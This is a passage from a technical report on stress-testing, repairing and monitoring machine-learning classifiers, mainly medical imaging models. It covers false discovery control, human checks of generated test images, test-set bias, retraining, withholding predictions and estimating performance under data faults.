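The team reduced the share of false findings by spending half of the queries on finding patterns and half on testing them. They converted each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when no pattern exists. One conversion is 0.5/√p, so a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5. The team could multiply e-values from successive tests of the same pattern, so three such results would give 125. The e-value version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works however the patterns are related, which suits a search whose findings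 often overlap. With ten candidate patterns and an accepted false discovery rate of 10%, reporting a single pattern requires an e-value of at least 100.

This cut false findings to around the target rate, but the methods also found 36% fewer real patterns on average. One reason is that the team had to fix the maximum number of patterns in advance, which made the standard of evidence stricter than necessary if the search tested fewer. Their method, DISCO, uses the number actually tested. On average, 7.1 of the 7.4 patterns it reported for text were confirmed, as were 6.9 of 7.1 for images. It was less successful at finding when a model draws symmetrical patterns correctly, averaging 1.1 confirmed findings compared with 2.3 for the research-log method without any control on false findings. A confirmed pattern may also hold only for prompts written in the style of the test.

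### Checks for simulated cases

More data can't correct a failure that comes from an unrealistic image or a wrong label. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) therefore uses human judges to check two things about each generated failure: whether the input is a valid example of its kind, and whether it still has the label of the case it came from. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* uses the same two checks, with several people judging each image.

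Suppose a generator alters 1,000 X-rays of healthy lungs and a classifier finds pneumonia in 200 of them. Radiologists judge 150 of the 200 realistic and find that 120 of those still show healthy lungs, which leaves 120 candidate failures. In the other 30 realistic images, the generator may have added signs of disease, so the classifier's answer could be right.

The radiologists should not know the classifier's answers, and should also judge a random sample of the images it got right. If they reject 40% of the apparent failures but only 5% of the correctly classified images, the search has been favouring the generator's mistakes. Automatic filters can reduce the number of images people review, but the team has to check a sample of the filters' decisions too.

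An image can pass both checks and still contain a trace of the generator that no person can see. The best way to rule this out is to look for the same failure in real cases. If chest drains seem to cause false alarms in the simulation, the team can collect real X-rays of patients with a drain and no collapsed lung. Twelve false alarms in 30 such patients would give a rate of 40%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 58%. If the usual rate is 5%, that is enough to confirm a serious weakness but not to measure it precisely. When no real cases exist, the team can still use the simulated failure to decide what data to collect, but should report it as unconfirmed.

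### Why accelerated testing doesn't carry over from hardware

A classifier's errors on very blurred images are not enough by themselves to estimate its everyday failure rate. That would require knowing how the two are related, as engineers do when they use accelerated tests to estimate how long a product will last. They might run components at a very high temperature, record when they fail, and use a known relationship between heat and wear to calculate their lifetime at normal temperatures.

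Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that this fails because nobody knows enough about how image classifiers go wrong. An accelerated test is informative only if engineers understand what causes the failure and how it depends on the stress. A classifier probably has many interacting causes of failure, and researchers can discover them only by testing, which may miss some. For example, testing an animal classifier on well-lit photographs reveals some weak points but not that it fails in the dark. If most of a classifier's errors at a clinic come from unusual anatomy, a curve of accuracy against blur can't predict how many errors it will make there.

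They make a related objection to any test set that nobody drew at random. In a slightly simplified form, the expected squared error of its accuracy estimate is

ρ² × (N − n)/n × σ²,

where N is the number of cases the model will meet, n is the number tested, σ² is the variance of right and wrong answers, and ρ is the correlation between a case being in the test set and the model getting it right. With a million future images, 10,000 test images and a correlation of only 0.01, the estimate is about as good as one from a random sample of 100. For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, it would typically be off by 3 percentage points. Collecting more images in the same way doesn't remove the bias, and the test set alone can't reveal ρ.

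Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to uses in which someone must show that a failure rate is below a set maximum. Even then, a hospital can estimate a model's failure rate on its own X-rays by testing the model on every X-ray it took in a year, which is close to a random sample provided the X-rays don't change much from year to year. The result applies to other hospitals only if their X-rays are similar. Comparisons don't require a random sample of all possible images. If a model changes its diagnosis for 20 of 100 patients when staff photograph them with a second camera, the team has found a fault, even if it doesn't know how stress test results relate to everyday errors.

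### Collecting data and retraining

Once a team has confirmed a weakness, the most direct fix is to retrain the model with more cases of the kind it gets wrong. *Regulating AI Adaptation* (2024) reports that models for detecting a collapsed lung lost up to 0.18 in AUC at other hospitals. Retraining with data from those hospitals raised AUC in every case, by 0.075 on average and by up to 0.23. Yet only six of 416 FDA-approved AI devices had reported an update with retraining. At the time, most changes required a new application, and companies with few customers may not have been able to afford regular updates.

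Before paying to collect a lot more data, a team can test whether it is likely to help. Subbaswamy and colleagues did this for the patients with anaemia and a nonspecific lung disease, on whom their model had an AUC of 0.81. They retrained the model with increasing numbers of these patients and kept the rest of the training data the same. With 2,000 of them, the group's AUC rose to a level comparable to that of many of the other weak groups, and the AUC for all patients also rose. If the group's AUC had stayed flat, that would have suggested a different cause, such as a model too simple for the task or a missing measurement.

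There may not be 2,000 patients with a rare condition. *A Roadmap for Boosting Model Generalizability for Predicting Hospital Encounters for Asthma* proposes copying the training records of groups on which the model performs poorly, with more copies for smaller groups, and using a two-model design to protect performance on everyone else. Copying gives these groups more weight in training but adds no variation beyond that in the original records.

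### Why a repaired model needs new test cases

The cases that exposed a failure are a poor test of the repair, because the team chose them knowing the original model got them wrong. Suppose that model errs on 100 of 1,000 patients. A retrained copy that is no more accurate also errs on 100, but only 60 of those patients are the same. The copy gets 40 of the original 100 failures right, so it seems to have fixed 40% of the errors. It has also made 40 new errors, which the team will see only if it tests the other 900 patients.

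Testing repeated attempts on the same data adds another bias. If a team scores 20 versions of a model on the same 100 cases, and all are 60% accurate and make independent errors, the best will score about 69% on average. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) therefore recommends using a test set only once and finding unseen data after any further tuning, but acknowledges that such data are scarce in medicine.

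A compromise is to reuse test data under strict rules. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) treats each proposed update as another test in a series and limits the chance of approving at least one unacceptable update. Its procedures approved more acceptable updates than earlier methods. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes reusing patients from an earlier clinical trial to evaluate an updated model. Reusing them is valid only if the two trials are comparable, which requires, for example, that doctors follow both models' recommendations and treat patients with the same prediction the same way.

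A team with enough data can hold back several sets of difficult cases at the start and use a new one to test each version it seriously considers releasing. It should also rerun the older stress tests, because retraining can bring back a fault that an earlier version had fixed.

### Restricting the use and withholding predictions

If a repair would take too long, the maker can exclude the affected patients from the intended use. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* explains that subgroup results in an application to the FDA mostly go into the device's labelling. Excluding patients is quick, but staff have to read the label and recognise the patients it describes. A pharmacy assistant can easily ask a customer's age but may not know whether the customer has cataracts. The excluded patients also lose any benefit the model offered. If 500 of 10,000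 customers have cataracts, eye specialists may have to examine 500 more people.

Another option is to withhold the model's least certain predictions and refer those cases to a person. Suppose a model makes 80 errors on 1,000 photographs, and 30 of them are among the 100 photographs on which it is least confident. Referring those 100 to a specialist leaves 50 errors among the other 900, so the error rate on the answers the model gives falls from 8% to 5.6%. The model was more confident in those 50 wrong answers, so staff will have less reason to question them.

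The team should also check which customers the model withholds predictions for. If 70 of the 100 photographs without predictions belong to the 150 customers with cataracts, almost half of those customers will have to wait for a specialist.

Some systems reject inputs that look unlike the training data. Goldman and Tsotsos point out that a car can't switch off its vision on a motorway because the scene is unfamiliar. Developers also evaluate the rejection on a test set, which may lack the same unusual cases as the original test.

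### Monitoring a model before the outcomes are known

Staff can repeat the tests for weak groups as new patients arrive, but they often learn the correct answers too late. A lender may wait months to find out whether a borrower defaults. In the meantime, many teams track changes in the input data, which are only weakly related to changes in accuracy. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to estimate current performance by reproducing the data changes on older cases with known outcomes.

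The difficulty is that the same change in the data can have two very different causes. If a music service's records show its users listening less, the users may really be losing interest, and more of them will cancel. Or a fault may have prevented the software from matching users to their listening history, so that it recorded zeros for people who are as active as ever. The method handles changes in the population and faults in the data separately:

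1. Keep a record of how the system produced each input, such as whether a lookup failed or how old the data were. Compare current records with those for the older cases to identify faults.
2. Reproduce each fault on the older cases. If age is now missing for 60% of people, delete it for 60% of the older cases and fill the gaps as the live system does.
3. Reweight the older cases to match the current population, using only information that the faults have not affected.
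4. Run the model on the altered cases and compute its weighted score. This is the estimate of current performance.
5. Repeat without one of the faults. The difference between the two scores is the estimated benefit of repairing it.

For example, suppose a hospital model errs on 4% of younger and 10% of older patients when it has their blood results, and on 6% and 30% when it doesn't. Older patients used to make up 20% of admissions and now make up 40%, and a fault has removed the blood results of half the patients in each group. Unadjusted cases from before these changes give an error rate of 5.2%. Reproducing the fault and the new age mix raises the estimate to 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. Repairing the fault would lower this to 6.4%, a reduction of 4.6 percentage points. Using the old age mix, the estimated reduction would be only 2.8 points.

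Leest and colleagues added faults to real datasets and tested the method on them. The table shows the average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points, when the fault was missing data. TableShift is a collection of 12 datasets.

| Method | TableShift | Music service cancellations | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that nothing has changed | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Ordinary importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
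| Reproduce the fault only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Reproduce the population change only | 2.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Reproduce both | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes also gave the best estimates in most of the other comparisons. But for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave the best estimate of the F1 score, a measure that combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of cases caught. Including the population change reduced the average error in estimates of a repair's benefit in every comparison.

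These results depend on knowing which faults are present. When the researchers introduced four faults at once but gave the method only some of them, its estimates became less accurate as more were left out. They have not yet tested the method on a live system.

They also followed the music service's model through 12 weeks with five artificial faults and outcomes that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a lookup failed for a large share of users, but repairing it would have made little difference. Correcting the payment categories would have helped more. In week 9, correcting the currency units was by far the most valuable repair, although it looked slightly harmful when the researchers left out the population change. By week 12, replacing out-of-date listening data with current data would have lowered the F1 score, because the model would have caught fewer of the users who cancelled.

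The method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the cancellation rate nearly doubled. The artificial faults didn't cause the fall, and the researchers couldn't find out what did. Reweighting can't reproduce a change in how people with the same recorded characteristics behave, just as it can't predict the effect of a new treatment, so a team using the method still needs to check some recent outcomes as early as it can.
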